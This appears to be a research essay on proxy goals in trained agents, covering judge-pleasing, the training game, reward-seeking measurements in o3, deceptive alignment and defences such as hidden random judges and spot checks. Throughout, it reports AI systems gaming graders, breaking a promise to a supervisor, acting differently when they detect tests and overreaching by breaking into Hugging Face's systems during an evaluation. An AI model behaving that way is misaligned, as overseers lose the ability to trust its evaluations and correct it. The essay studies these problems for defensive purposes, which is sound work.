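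Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, optimize performance in the target environment directly. Their method trains a policy under one set of randomization ranges, measures its return in the target environment, and uses the result to choose better ranges. In symbols, it looks for

$$\arg\max_{\phi}\; J_{\text{real}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big),$$

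where $\phi$ describes the ranges, $\theta^*(\phi)$ is the policy that results from training on them and $J_{\text{real}}$ is its return in the target environment.

They tried this in simulation on a hopping robot with 9 parameters and a walking robot with 15. The optimized ranges raised the return over the initial ranges by an average of 102% for the hopper and 80% for the walker, with five seeds each. The initial ranges were untuned defaults, and the "real" environment was a second simulator, so the gains may be smaller over carefully chosen ranges on a real robot.

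If the target environment contained mazes where the floor and the pill didn't match, this search could show that randomizing the floor helps, provided the floor was a listed factor. But it would require measuring the agent's return in the target environment and training another policy for each measurement.

Leibovich and colleagues rank trained policies by multiplying two scores. The first measures performance in simulated environments held back from training, and the second measures how closely the network's response to real images resembles its response to simulated ones. This requires only a few dozen real images and no runs on the robot. However, a policy that follows the floor could score well on both if the floor matches the pill in the held-back mazes and in the real images.

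All three methods depend on information from the target environment, which a designer preparing for an unknown deployment doesn't have. Data from a trial deployment would help with links that are already broken there, but not with those that break later.

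## Proxies tied to the feedback process

The factors a designer might rank in this way are all properties of the environment. But an agent can also learn a proxy from its *judge*, meaning whatever produces its reward, such as a test suite, a reward model or a person. The proxy "get a high score from this judge" coincides with the intended goal as long as the judge is right. Varying the levels doesn't separate the two, because the same judge scores every level.

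### Why more varied levels don't help

Suppose a person watches a video of each episode in the pill maze and rewards the agent for going to the arm with the pill. In 5% of levels, the pill is in shadow and a red pebble in the other arm looks just like it on video, so the person rewards the agent for going to the pebble.

| Levels | Share | Policy that goes to the pill | Policy that pleases the judge |
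|---|---|---|---|
| Judge is right | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Judge is wrong | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward | | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Both policies earn the same reward when the judge is right, and the proxy policy earns more when the judge is wrong, so the reward doesn't favour the pill on any level. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that ran right earned less reward when the coin was moved. The pebble levels are also distinguishing levels, but their reward trains the agent towards the proxy.

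Write $V_J(\pi;\ell)$ for the return that the judge gives policy $\pi$ in level $\ell$. The policy $\pi_J$ that pleases the judge satisfies

$$V_J(\pi_J;\ell) \ge V_J(\pi;\ell) \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ and } \ell,$$

so it also has the highest average return under every distribution of levels. Randomizing the floor, the lighting or the pill's position changes the distribution and leaves the inequality alone. It could even make matters worse. If wider randomization produced more confusing videos and raised the judge's error rate from 5% to 20%, the advantage of pleasing the judge would grow from 0.05 to 0.20.

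Searching for high regret would backfire similarly. If the adversary computes regret from the judge's rewards, $\pi_J$ has zero regret everywhere, while the policy that goes to the pill has regret 1 in the pebble levels. The adversary would pick those levels and train the intended behaviour out of the agent. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to assume a reliable reward.

A judge's mistakes create a proxy only if they are systematic, so that the agent can predict them. If the mistakes were random, no policy could anticipate them, and the agent's best strategy would be to go to the pill.

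### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem for a system that answers questions. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But some plans would produce such a video even though the diamond is gone.

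The predictor must have worked out what happened to the diamond in such a case, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues would therefore like to train an extra part of the network, the *reporter*, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply reliable training answers only for situations that they understand, for instance because a weaker AI chose the plan and any tampering is obvious. At least two reporters would fit those answers:

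- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that answer.

If the training answers contain no human mistakes, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If the answers do contain mistakes, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces them. These two cases correspond to the two kinds of level in the maze. The reporters give different answers once a stronger AI finds plans that fool people, and by then no one can supply the correct answers.

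More cameras and more attentive viewers would reduce the number of mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get past them all. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* looks for training strategies that work even in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a strategy. It shows that training could produce a human simulator, which gives the answers a human would give, instead of a reporter that outputs what the model knows. According to the report, it isn't obvious which one training would find when the two have equal loss.

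### Playing the training game

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) applies the idea to an agent. She imagines a company training one very capable model on many kinds of tasks, with rewards based largely on human judgement. The model comes to understand that it is in training, who evaluates it and what those people tend to get wrong. It then earns the most reward by *playing the training game*, which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluators, even where this conflicts with their intentions. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained such a model in the 1400s, the model would have earned more reward by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun than by reporting it.

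She then considers six simple remedies, including more diverse training situations (which is close to domain randomization), better-informed evaluators, and *adversarial training*, where the company constructs situations that tempt the model to misbehave and penalizes it if it does. She expects these remedies to fix most everyday problems, such as prejudiced remarks or deleted files, but not to stop the model from playing the training game. Better-informed evaluators give the model an incentive to find what they still miss, and adversarial training gives it one to work out which situations are constructed.

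If the company removed every situation where dishonesty earns more reward than honesty, the two would only tie. In the maze, that would mean deleting the 5% of levels where the judge is wrong, so that both policies earn 1.0. Cotra thinks the training game would still be the more likely outcome, but she doesn't defend that claim in the essay. Her scenario also assumes a company that races ahead with only basic precautions, which she chose to make the argument clear, not as a forecast.

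### What language models have done since

Cotra and Christiano and colleagues had to rely mostly on thought experiments. Researchers have since looked for signs of judge-pleasing in trained language models, using two terms that are easy to confuse. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that exploits a flaw in the scoring, such as getting software tests to pass without solving the problem. *Reward-seeking* means acting on beliefs about what the judge rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) points out that neither implies the other. A model can exploit tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as it expects the judge to reward good behaviour.

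Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They looked for *metagaming*, reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both ability and good behaviour. In the behaviour tests, the share of answers where the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often.

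The model's behaviour did not change consistently alongside this reasoning. In many of the tests of good behaviour, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high as before. In one of these, where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, the rate fluctuated without a significant net change. Successful reward hacking remained very rare during this part of the training. The transcripts are also hard to interpret, and the critical forum post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether they show metagaming at all.

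Later safety training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of answers. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model stopped reasoning about the scoring in the second test or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

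Written reasoning is therefore an unreliable measure. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used something closer to a perturbation test, in which the factor they changed was the model's belief about its judge. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewards some behaviour $f$ while the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. They then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

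$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite}).$$

The gap is negative if the model follows its developer and positive if it follows the grader. Using two copies matters because a single set of documents might make a behaviour more common just by mentioning it often.

In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it couldn't finish the work without that tool. The table shows how often two versions of o3, from early and late in its training, broke the promise.

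| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so most of its gap comes from the copy that learned to expect a reward for honesty and became honest. That copy would look very well behaved in an ordinary test.

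In tests of programming style, the gap also grew during training when the documents set the grader against users, leadership or an invented EU law. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. All of these versions of o3 predate its safety training, so the numbers don't describe the model OpenAI released.

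Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model trained to hack rewards, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

These results fit with *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more often on unfamiliar prompts, because the models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. A flaw in one judge could therefore affect behaviour that the judge never scored.

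A model's goal of pleasing the judge can also be hard to detect from the outside. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) presents a publicly released language model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. Because the researchers trained it to behave this way as practice material for auditors, it doesn't show how often such goals arise without deliberate training.

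A recent case comes from an evaluation, where agents are scored but not trained. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organization METR, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Cotra told Axios that she was surprised by "how obsessively and in how much detail they think about the scorer" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so their conclusion about motives is tentative. The finding also doesn't show which part of the agents' training produced this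 interest.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described a milder general pattern in which agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner has argued since 2022 that reward-seeking is not the default result of reinforcement learning. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes reward as something that shapes an agent but that the agent need not want. If a robot gets a reward for picking up trash, training strengthens the parts of its network that recognize trash and steer the robot toward it. The robot may end up seeking trash without ever representing the reward.

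He returned to the question in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* (Turner, 2025). He says models that hack rewards almost always find unintended solutions to a task, such as writing the expected answers into their code, rather than trying to maximize the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards modifying its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

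One of Turner's original arguments was that an agent's goals form early in training, before it has learned about rewards, so it is unlikely to come to seek them. He has withdrawn this argument because language models learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning starts. He now thinks direct reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

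Several replies accept most of this but dispute how much it matters. One commenter on Turner's 2025 post believes that models like o3 want to solve the task, but interpret the task as something closer to what training rewards than to what people intended. The commenter expects this tendency, if it strengthens, to be dangerous for much the same reasons as pure reward-seeking. According to another reply, people who say a model wants reward often mean only that it does whatever the untampered reward function would score more highly.

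The writer gwern disagrees more fundamentally. According to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A reply there argues that a simple training algorithm with no concept of reward can produce an agent that plans how to get it. Evolution similarly produced people who plan, although it can't plan itself.

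Choosing what to randomize doesn't require settling much of this dispute. In the maze, an agent that learned to go to whatever looks like a pill on video would earn 1.0 on any distribution of levels, even without a concept of reward or of a judge. Its motive matters more after deployment. If nobody were watching, an agent that seeks pill-like things would presumably behave as before, while one that seeks approval might do anything.

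Turner's view weakens the step from "this policy earns more" to "training will find this policy". A commenter on *Article review: Discovering latent knowledge* makes the point about honest reporters. A grader that makes some mistakes doesn't automatically select a policy that exploits them, because training strengthens whatever computations happened to earn the reward. In the maze, the policy that goes to the pill earns an average only 0.05 below the best possible, so training that ends within 0.05 of the optimum could end there. The same tolerance let a proxy survive when distinguishing levels were rare, but here it protects the intended goal. Longer training may therefore also do harm. In Cheese on a Dish, extra training gradually removed the proxy when the proxy earned less on enough levels, whereas here extra training favours the proxy. The growth of o3's grader gap between the early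 and late versions fits that pattern.

### Drawing a hidden judge at random

If varying the levels can't separate the judge from the intended goal, a designer can try varying the judge. Suppose two people can score the pill maze, and each is wrong in 5% of levels. The designer picks one at random for each episode and doesn't reveal which. If their errors are independent, the levels divide as follows.

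| Judges who are wrong | Share of levels | Going to the pill earns | Going to the other arm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 1 | 0 |
| One | 9.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 1 |

Going to the pill still earns 0.95 on average. The best available policy goes to the other arm only when both judges are wrong, and earns 0.9525. Its advantage has fallen from 0.05 to 0.0025, the share of levels where both judges are wrong. If the judges are wrong in exactly the same levels, that share is 5% and the advantage is still 0.05. If half of each judge's errors coincide with the other's, the advantage is 0.025.

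In the middle row of the table, both arms give the same reward when the judges disagree, so an agent that always pleases the first judge also gets 0.9525, even though it goes to the wrong arm in 5% of levels. A third independent judge fixes this. The best available advantage is still 0.0025, but a policy that pleases only one of the three judges gets about 0.937, which is less than it would get by going to the pill.

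The agent also must not be able to tell which judge is scoring it. If it can, perhaps from the wording of the task, it can please each judge in turn and earn 1.0, which restores the full advantage of 0.05. Given how much o3 reasoned about its scoring, a designer shouldn't assume that a capable model will miss such clues.

Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. Two people who watch the same video will both mistake the pebble for the pill, so a second camera angle would help more than a second viewer. Reward models trained on the same human choices are likely to share those people's preferences. Different groups of people may share fewer preferences, as the conflict between LMArena and HH-RLHF over refusals suggests. But choosing different judges can't remove a mistake that every available judge makes. In the vault example, everyone who sees only the camera's picture of the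 diamond will be fooled.

### Checking a sample more carefully

A designer could instead have someone walk into the maze and look for the pill, which is reliable but too slow to do every time. Suppose this careful check replaces the ordinary judge in a share $s$ of episodes and is never wrong. Where the ordinary judge would be wrong, going to the pill now earns $s$ on average and going to the pebble earns $1-s$. The advantage of pleasing the ordinary judge is then

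$$0.05\,(1-2s).$$

Checking 10% of episodes lowers it only from 0.05 to 0.04, and removing it takes checks on half of all episodes.

Penalties make rare checks more effective. If the agent loses $L$ points whenever a check catches it in the wrong arm, pleasing the judge stops paying once

$$L > \frac{1-2s}{s}.$$

The penalty has to exceed 8 points when 10% of episodes are checked, and 98 points when 1% are checked. Penalties that large make the checker's mistakes very harmful, and would give an agent good reason to learn what the checker gets wrong.

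The agent must also be unable to tell which episodes the designer will check. Otherwise it can go to the pill in those and please the ordinary judge in the rest, as Cotra expected of a model that can recognize constructed temptations. Even if the agent can't tell, the reward favours the proxy wherever the ordinary judge and the careful check are both wrong. This is rare for a pill in a maze, but it may be common for a long piece of research that even an expert can't fully verify.

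### Changing the training instructions

Another approach keeps the same judge but changes the model's instructions. One simple remedy Cotra considered was telling a model not to cheat when it plays a game. *Inoculation prompting* does nearly the opposite. During training, the instructions ask for or permit the behaviour that the flawed judge rewards, and developers remove those instructions after training. A model that exploits the judge in training is then following its instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to disregard people's intentions.

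According to Højmark and colleagues, this narrows the difference between the behaviour developers intend and the behaviour training rewards. They describe it as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog (2025) reports that good instructions are hard to choose in advance, because how strongly an instruction elicits a behaviour only roughly predicts how well it will protect the model. It also reports that longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

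This remedy removes none of the judge's errors. Satisfying the judge still earns 1.0 in the maze, and the model still practises doing so. The method works only if the model behaves differently under ordinary instructions. The designer must also know roughly what the judge gets wrong, because the training instructions have to fit the behaviour that the judge mistakenly rewards.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalizing models for openly reasoning about their judge could teach them to avoid detection. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that training away the reward-seekers that people notice could leave models with motives that are harder to remove, such as gaining influence. Højmark and colleagues recommend measuring reward-seeking at intervals during training, so that developers can see whether it grows. To keep that measurement useful, a designer would have to avoid training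 the model to score well on it, since the model would then treat it as another judge to satisfy.

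## The argument that unanticipated proxies are the most dangerous

A designer who knows that a judge is flawed can at least watch for an agent that exploits the flaw. Nobody watches for a proxy that nobody has thought of, so it is tempting to conclude that unanticipated proxies are the most dangerous kind. That conclusion combines three claims:

- Most proxies that remain after randomization are unanticipated, because the designer has varied the others away.
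- Unanticipated proxies do more harm, because nobody has built a test, monitor or fallback for them.
- More capable agents will find proxies for which people have no concept.

A proxy is anticipated if someone on the project named it before deployment. The three claims draw on different arguments, and any of them could be true without the others.

### Which proxies remain after randomization

The claim about leftover proxies assumes that designers vary every proxy they think of, that varying it works, and that they don't think of everything. The last assumption is the safest. In Shah and colleagues' examples from medical imaging, one classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and another was more likely to diagnose pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. People missed these proxies in still images, and a long deployment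 depends on far more things staying constant, such as peace between major powers and a supply of cheap clean water.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect that many proxies will remain. Training data usually fit many objectives besides the intended one, and a more complex environment offers more possible proxies. If a designer wants training to find the intended goal first, then for each objective that is easier to find, the training must include a level that distinguishes it from the intended goal.

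Hubinger and colleagues suggest measuring how easy an objective is to find by the length of its description in bits. There are $2^k - 1$ strings shorter than $k$ bits, so a goal that takes 20 bits to describe could have about a million alternatives that are easier to find. They therefore expect the task to become exponentially harder as the goal gets more complex.

But one level can rule out many competitors. Moving the pill in the maze separates it from the floor, the poster and the hum at once. If each new kind of level ruled out half of the remaining competitors, 20 kinds would rule out nearly all of the million. The actual rate may be lower, especially for target-attached features, but a designer can't tell how many levels are needed from the number of competitors alone.

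A similar argument applies to penalties. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, warn that penalizing the misbehaviour people catch also rewards misbehaviour too subtle for them to notice. They cite an experiment in which digital organisms evolved to recognize when they were being evaluated, stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resumed it afterwards.

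The weakest assumption is that designers vary every proxy they know about. Some known proxies are too expensive to vary, and others, like a judge's systematic mistakes, stay in place however much the levels vary. Let $K$ be the number of anticipated proxies, $r$ the share of them that remain, and $U$ the number of unanticipated proxies that remain. The unanticipated share of the leftovers is

$$\frac{U}{U + rK}.$$

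If a task has 15 anticipated proxies and 5 unanticipated ones, and the designer removes 12 of the 15, the unanticipated ones make up 63% of those left. If the designer removes only 6, they make up 36%, and if moving the target also happens to remove 4 of the 5 unanticipated ones, their share falls to 10%. So the claim that most of the remaining proxies are unanticipated can easily be false, and it's more likely to be false for a task like writing good answers, where many known proxies are hard to remove.

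One reply is that the designer can watch the known leftovers, so their number matters less. That reply depends on the claim about harm.

### Whether unanticipated proxies do more harm

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), Li, Hays and colleagues make a version of this claim about testing. Failures that haven't yet appeared are harder to deal with, they note, because a developer who has already seen an agent leak a password-like key or delete a database can fix the problem or plan for its return.

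Shah and colleagues add that many systems may depend on the same constant. If it changes, a few of them fail, and their failures push the world further from the conditions the other systems were trained on. Hubinger and colleagues describe a scenario by Paul Christiano in which society relies on so many automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together.

However, the harm depends on what the proxy leads the agent to do, not on who foresaw it. The definition of catastrophe proposed by Marklund and colleagues makes this easy to see. It uses the *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$, which is how well things go if nobody deploys the agent, and the *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$, which is how well they go if events bear no relation to human preferences. An agent that achieves the value $V$ has undone this fraction of what people had:

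$$\frac{V^{\emptyset} - V}{V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}}.$$

Suppose the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A robot that knocks over a vase might leave 99.9, for a fraction of 0.1%, and an agent that wrecks a country's power grid might leave 40, for a fraction of 60%. The formula gives the same fractions whether or not anyone foresaw the failures.

An obvious proxy could also lead to disaster. Shah and colleagues imagine a capable system that writes software changes and has learned to seek clicks on the button that accepts them. It breaks into financial systems and uses the stolen money to bribe people to click. They consider this exact story implausible, but any programmer could have named its proxy. Anticipating a proxy doesn't guarantee that people will prevent the harm, either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer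 worked, which is close to a preoccupation that Cotra had described four years earlier.

The best reply is that foresight affects how long the harm continues. If an agent wastes $100 an hour and a monitor catches it within a day, the loss is $2,400. If nobody notices for 90 days, the same behaviour costs $216,000. An unanticipated proxy is therefore worse than an otherwise identical anticipated one. The difference shrinks if a general monitor, such as a spending alarm, would catch both, or if the agent does irreversible damage in the first minute, too soon for any monitor to prevent it.

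Anticipated and unanticipated proxies probably differ in other ways too. Designers look hardest for whatever could do the most damage, so the proxies they miss may be less harmful on average. But they may also miss proxies that matter only in situations too strange to imagine. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

### When people foresee the pattern but not the goal

Designers can also anticipate a proxy to varying degrees, which matters most for *deceptive alignment*. This is Hubinger and colleagues' term for an agent that behaves as its designer wants only because it expects that training would otherwise change its goal.

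They illustrate this with a robot in a small grid. The designer wants it to reach corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B in as many episodes as possible. It goes through two training episodes, then three after deployment, when training can no longer change it. If it goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its goal with A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and reaches B in all three episodes after deployment.

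This requires that the robot

- care about what happens after the next training update,
- understand roughly what training selects for,
- expect the threat of modification to end.

Hubinger and colleagues think sufficiently varied training would eventually force an agent to learn what its designer wants. But the agent could learn this as a fact about its situation without adopting it as a goal. Such an agent would act as intended in every training level, whatever the designer randomized, because every level would still be part of training. A designer can disguise some tests as deployment, but this works only if the agent believes it has been deployed.

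The argument is theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that systems at the time did not pose this danger. It still complicates the claim that unanticipated proxies do the most harm. Shah and colleagues expect the worst cases of goal misgeneralization to be those where a model actively deceives people about what it is doing. Researchers have anticipated such deception for years, so they can look for signs of it. But they can't say in advance which goal a deceptive agent would have, so they can't randomize it.

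### Proxies for which people have no concept

People did not expect a ruler in a photograph to be a proxy, but they already had the concept of a ruler. According to the stronger claim about missing concepts, a capable agent might follow a proxy that nobody could describe even after finding it, such as some regularity across thousands of pixels. Nobody could identify such a proxy in advance by making lists, brainstorming or using a language model.

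For this to happen, a network must represent features that people don't, at least one of these features must correlate with the intended goal during training, and training must lead the network to pursue it rather than the proxies that people can name. Hubinger and colleagues give some support to the idea that complex environments contain more proxies, but they don't argue that people would lack concepts for them. Langosco and colleagues expect it to be very hard to predict which goals an advanced system will learn, but that could be true even if people had names for every possible goal.

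However, more capable agents may be easier to understand in some respects. Ngo and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and developed many human chess concepts. These included "king safety", which programmers had written by hand into Stockfish, another top chess program. In CoinRun, researchers could interpret far more features in the agents that performed best on new levels than in those that had memorized a few levels.

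Neither result settles the matter, because a search for human concepts can't show what else a network has learned, and even the best CoinRun agents had some features that nobody could interpret. Reported examples are also biased toward proxies that people can describe. The opponent's paddle in Pong went unnoticed for years but was simple to describe once someone found it. A proxy that researchers couldn't describe would probably appear in their results only as an unexplained failure.

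The closest evidence in favour may come from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier fail. Langosco and colleagues mention a debate over whether these reflect bugs or features. If they reflect features, the classifier has learned patterns that predict the label but that people don't perceive. That would show that networks can use such patterns, but not that agents adopt them as goals, or that they do so more often as they become more capable.

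Researchers could test this last point by placing two equally reliable proxies in a maze, such as a sand floor and a faint statistical pattern spread over the whole image, and training agents with networks of several sizes. They could separate the two proxies after training and measure which one each agent followed. If agents with larger networks followed the pattern and those with smaller networks followed the sand, that would support the claim.

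Even then, a designer might not need to understand the pattern, since moving the target would break its link with a pattern in the background. An unidentified feature attached to the target itself would be much harder to deal with, because nobody would know to vary it.

### Estimating how many proxies remain unfound

Biologists use *capture-recapture* to estimate the size of an animal population that they can't count. They catch some animals, tag and release them, then catch a second group and see how many have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the method and notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in large programs. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspection.

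Two independent searches for proxies can take the place of the two catches. Suppose search A finds 12 proxies, search B finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. Search A found 8 of B's 10, so it seems to find about 80% of what exists. If its 12 are 80% of the total, the total is 15. In general, if the searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ proxies with $m$ in common, the estimate is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15.$$

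The two lists contain 14 different proxies, so the estimate is that one remains unfound.

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 8 | 4 |
| A missed it | 2 | 1 (estimated) |

The designer has to record what each search found before merging the lists. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops methods for inspections without a record of the overlap, and argues that such a record should make the estimate more precise. The searchers also have to agree on what counts as the same proxy. If A writes "move right" and B writes "go to the wall", someone must decide whether these are one proxy or two.

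The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. If only 6 proxies had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 20, with 4 unfound.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes every proxy is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 40 proxies. Eight are so conspicuous that both searches always find them, and 32 are obscure. Search A finds 4 of the obscure ones and search B finds 2, with none in common. (If each search finds its obscure proxies at random, this happens about three times in four.) The searches again find 12 and 10 proxies with 8 in common, so the estimate is again 15. This implies that only one proxy remains unfound, when 26 do.

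The conspicuous proxies create the overlap, which makes both searches look thorough. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that each search finds a given proxy, and bars mark averages over all $N$ proxies, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{\operatorname{cov}(p_1, p_2)}{\bar p_1\,\bar p_2}}.$$

The covariance is positive when proxies that are easy for one search to find tend to be easy for the other, and the estimate is then too low. This is likely for two colleagues with the same training, or two language models that learned from much the same text. If the searches specialize in different things, such as images and time limits, they may share few findings, and the estimate will be too high.

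The formula can't be applied to the obscure proxies alone, because the searches have none in common and, as *Context Engineering* notes, the formula is undefined when the overlap is zero. The counts also don't reflect proxies that neither search could find. A designer should therefore usually treat 15 as a low estimate. An estimate of several unfound proxies would be a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of one is weak evidence that the search is nearly complete.

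### Estimating the chance of a new failure

Li and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the next test will show a kind of failure that no earlier test has shown, which statisticians call the *missing mass*. This may be more useful than a count of the unfound kinds of failure, since a hundred that almost never occur could matter less than one that occurs every day.

Their method resembles a bet. Suppose a bettor doubts that new kinds of failure still appear with probability $u$ or more. After each test, the bettor's money changes by the factor

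$$1 + \lambda\,(u - X_t),$$

where $X_t$ is 1 if test $t$ shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If new failures really do have a probability of at least $u$, the bettor can't expect to gain. A large profit is therefore evidence that the probability is lower.

With $u$ at 1% and $\lambda$ at 1, each test without a new failure adds 1% to the bettor's money. After 302 such tests in a row, the money has grown more than twentyfold, which is enough for 95% confidence. A bettor who started with the first test would probably lose nearly everything, because early tests find many new failures. Li and colleagues therefore divide the stake among all possible starting points, which makes their method slower than this example. In return, a developer can check the result after every test and stop at any time without invalidating the guarantee. On records of real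 coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than the simpler alternatives Li and colleagues tried.

The basic guarantee depends on the tests resembling deployment. If the floor matches the pill in every test, thousands of tests without a new failure provide no evidence about the agent's behavior in mazes where the two differ. An extension allows for differences between testing and deployment, but only known ones. Someone also has to recognize each failure, and an agent that behaves well whenever it detects a test would give them none to find.

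Rare failures are hard to detect even when the tests are realistic. An agent that causes harm in 1% of cases has about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 tests without causing harm, so a clean record is strong evidence against that rate. If the agent causes harm once in a million cases, the chance is 99.9%, and the same record is almost no evidence against that rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the boundary between these two cases. An audit of eight sets of safety tests found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

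### Defences that don't need the proxy's name

No estimate can show that a list of proxies is complete, so it matters whether a defence depends on such a list. Designers must name the proxy before they can randomize the floor, hide the opponent in Pong or watch for excess key collection, but other defences require different knowledge.

| Defence | What it requires instead of the proxy's name |
|---|---|
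| Move the target | A target that can move, with a reward that follows it |
| Search for levels with high regret | A correct reward and levels where the proxy fails |
| Ask a person when several models disagree | Models that have learned different rules |
| Search for inputs that lead to a bad outcome | A way to recognize the outcome |
| Look inside the agent for signs of deception | A way to recognize those signs |
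| Limit what the agent can do | Knowledge of which actions are dangerous |

Several rules can fit the same data. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from a traveller's past choices. It scores each flight by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. The traveller's true weights for these are −1, −5 and −3, but her past choices also fit weights of 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights.

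Suppose the assistant keeps both sets of weights and compares two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 8. The true weights score them −4 and −11, while the others score them 4 and 10. The two sets favor different flights, so the assistant should ask, even if nobody suspected that it might come to prefer night flights. Shah and colleagues caution that an assistant that acts only when all its models agree may ask too often, while one that averages them depends heavily on how plausible it considered each model at the start. If every model has learned the same proxy, they will all agree and the assistant won't ask.

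Searching for bad outcomes requires naming a harm instead of a proxy. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* builds on Christiano's idea of "acceptable" behaviour, a minimum standard chosen so that a model is good enough if it always meets the standard and also earns a high average reward. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried a narrow version with a system that filters a language model's stories. The standard was to avoid injuries, and people used a tool to look for passages that the filter wrongly let through. They didn't have to know which words or plots misled the filter, but they did have to recognize an injury, which is much easier than recognizing a subtle flaw in a long piece of research.

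Looking inside the agent could help in what Shah and colleagues consider the worst cases, because an agent that deceives people must represent, in some form, that its actions aren't what they want. A tool that detected this knowledge would work whatever the agent's goal was. But Shah and colleagues warn that training against such a tool may produce an agent that deceives the tool as well.

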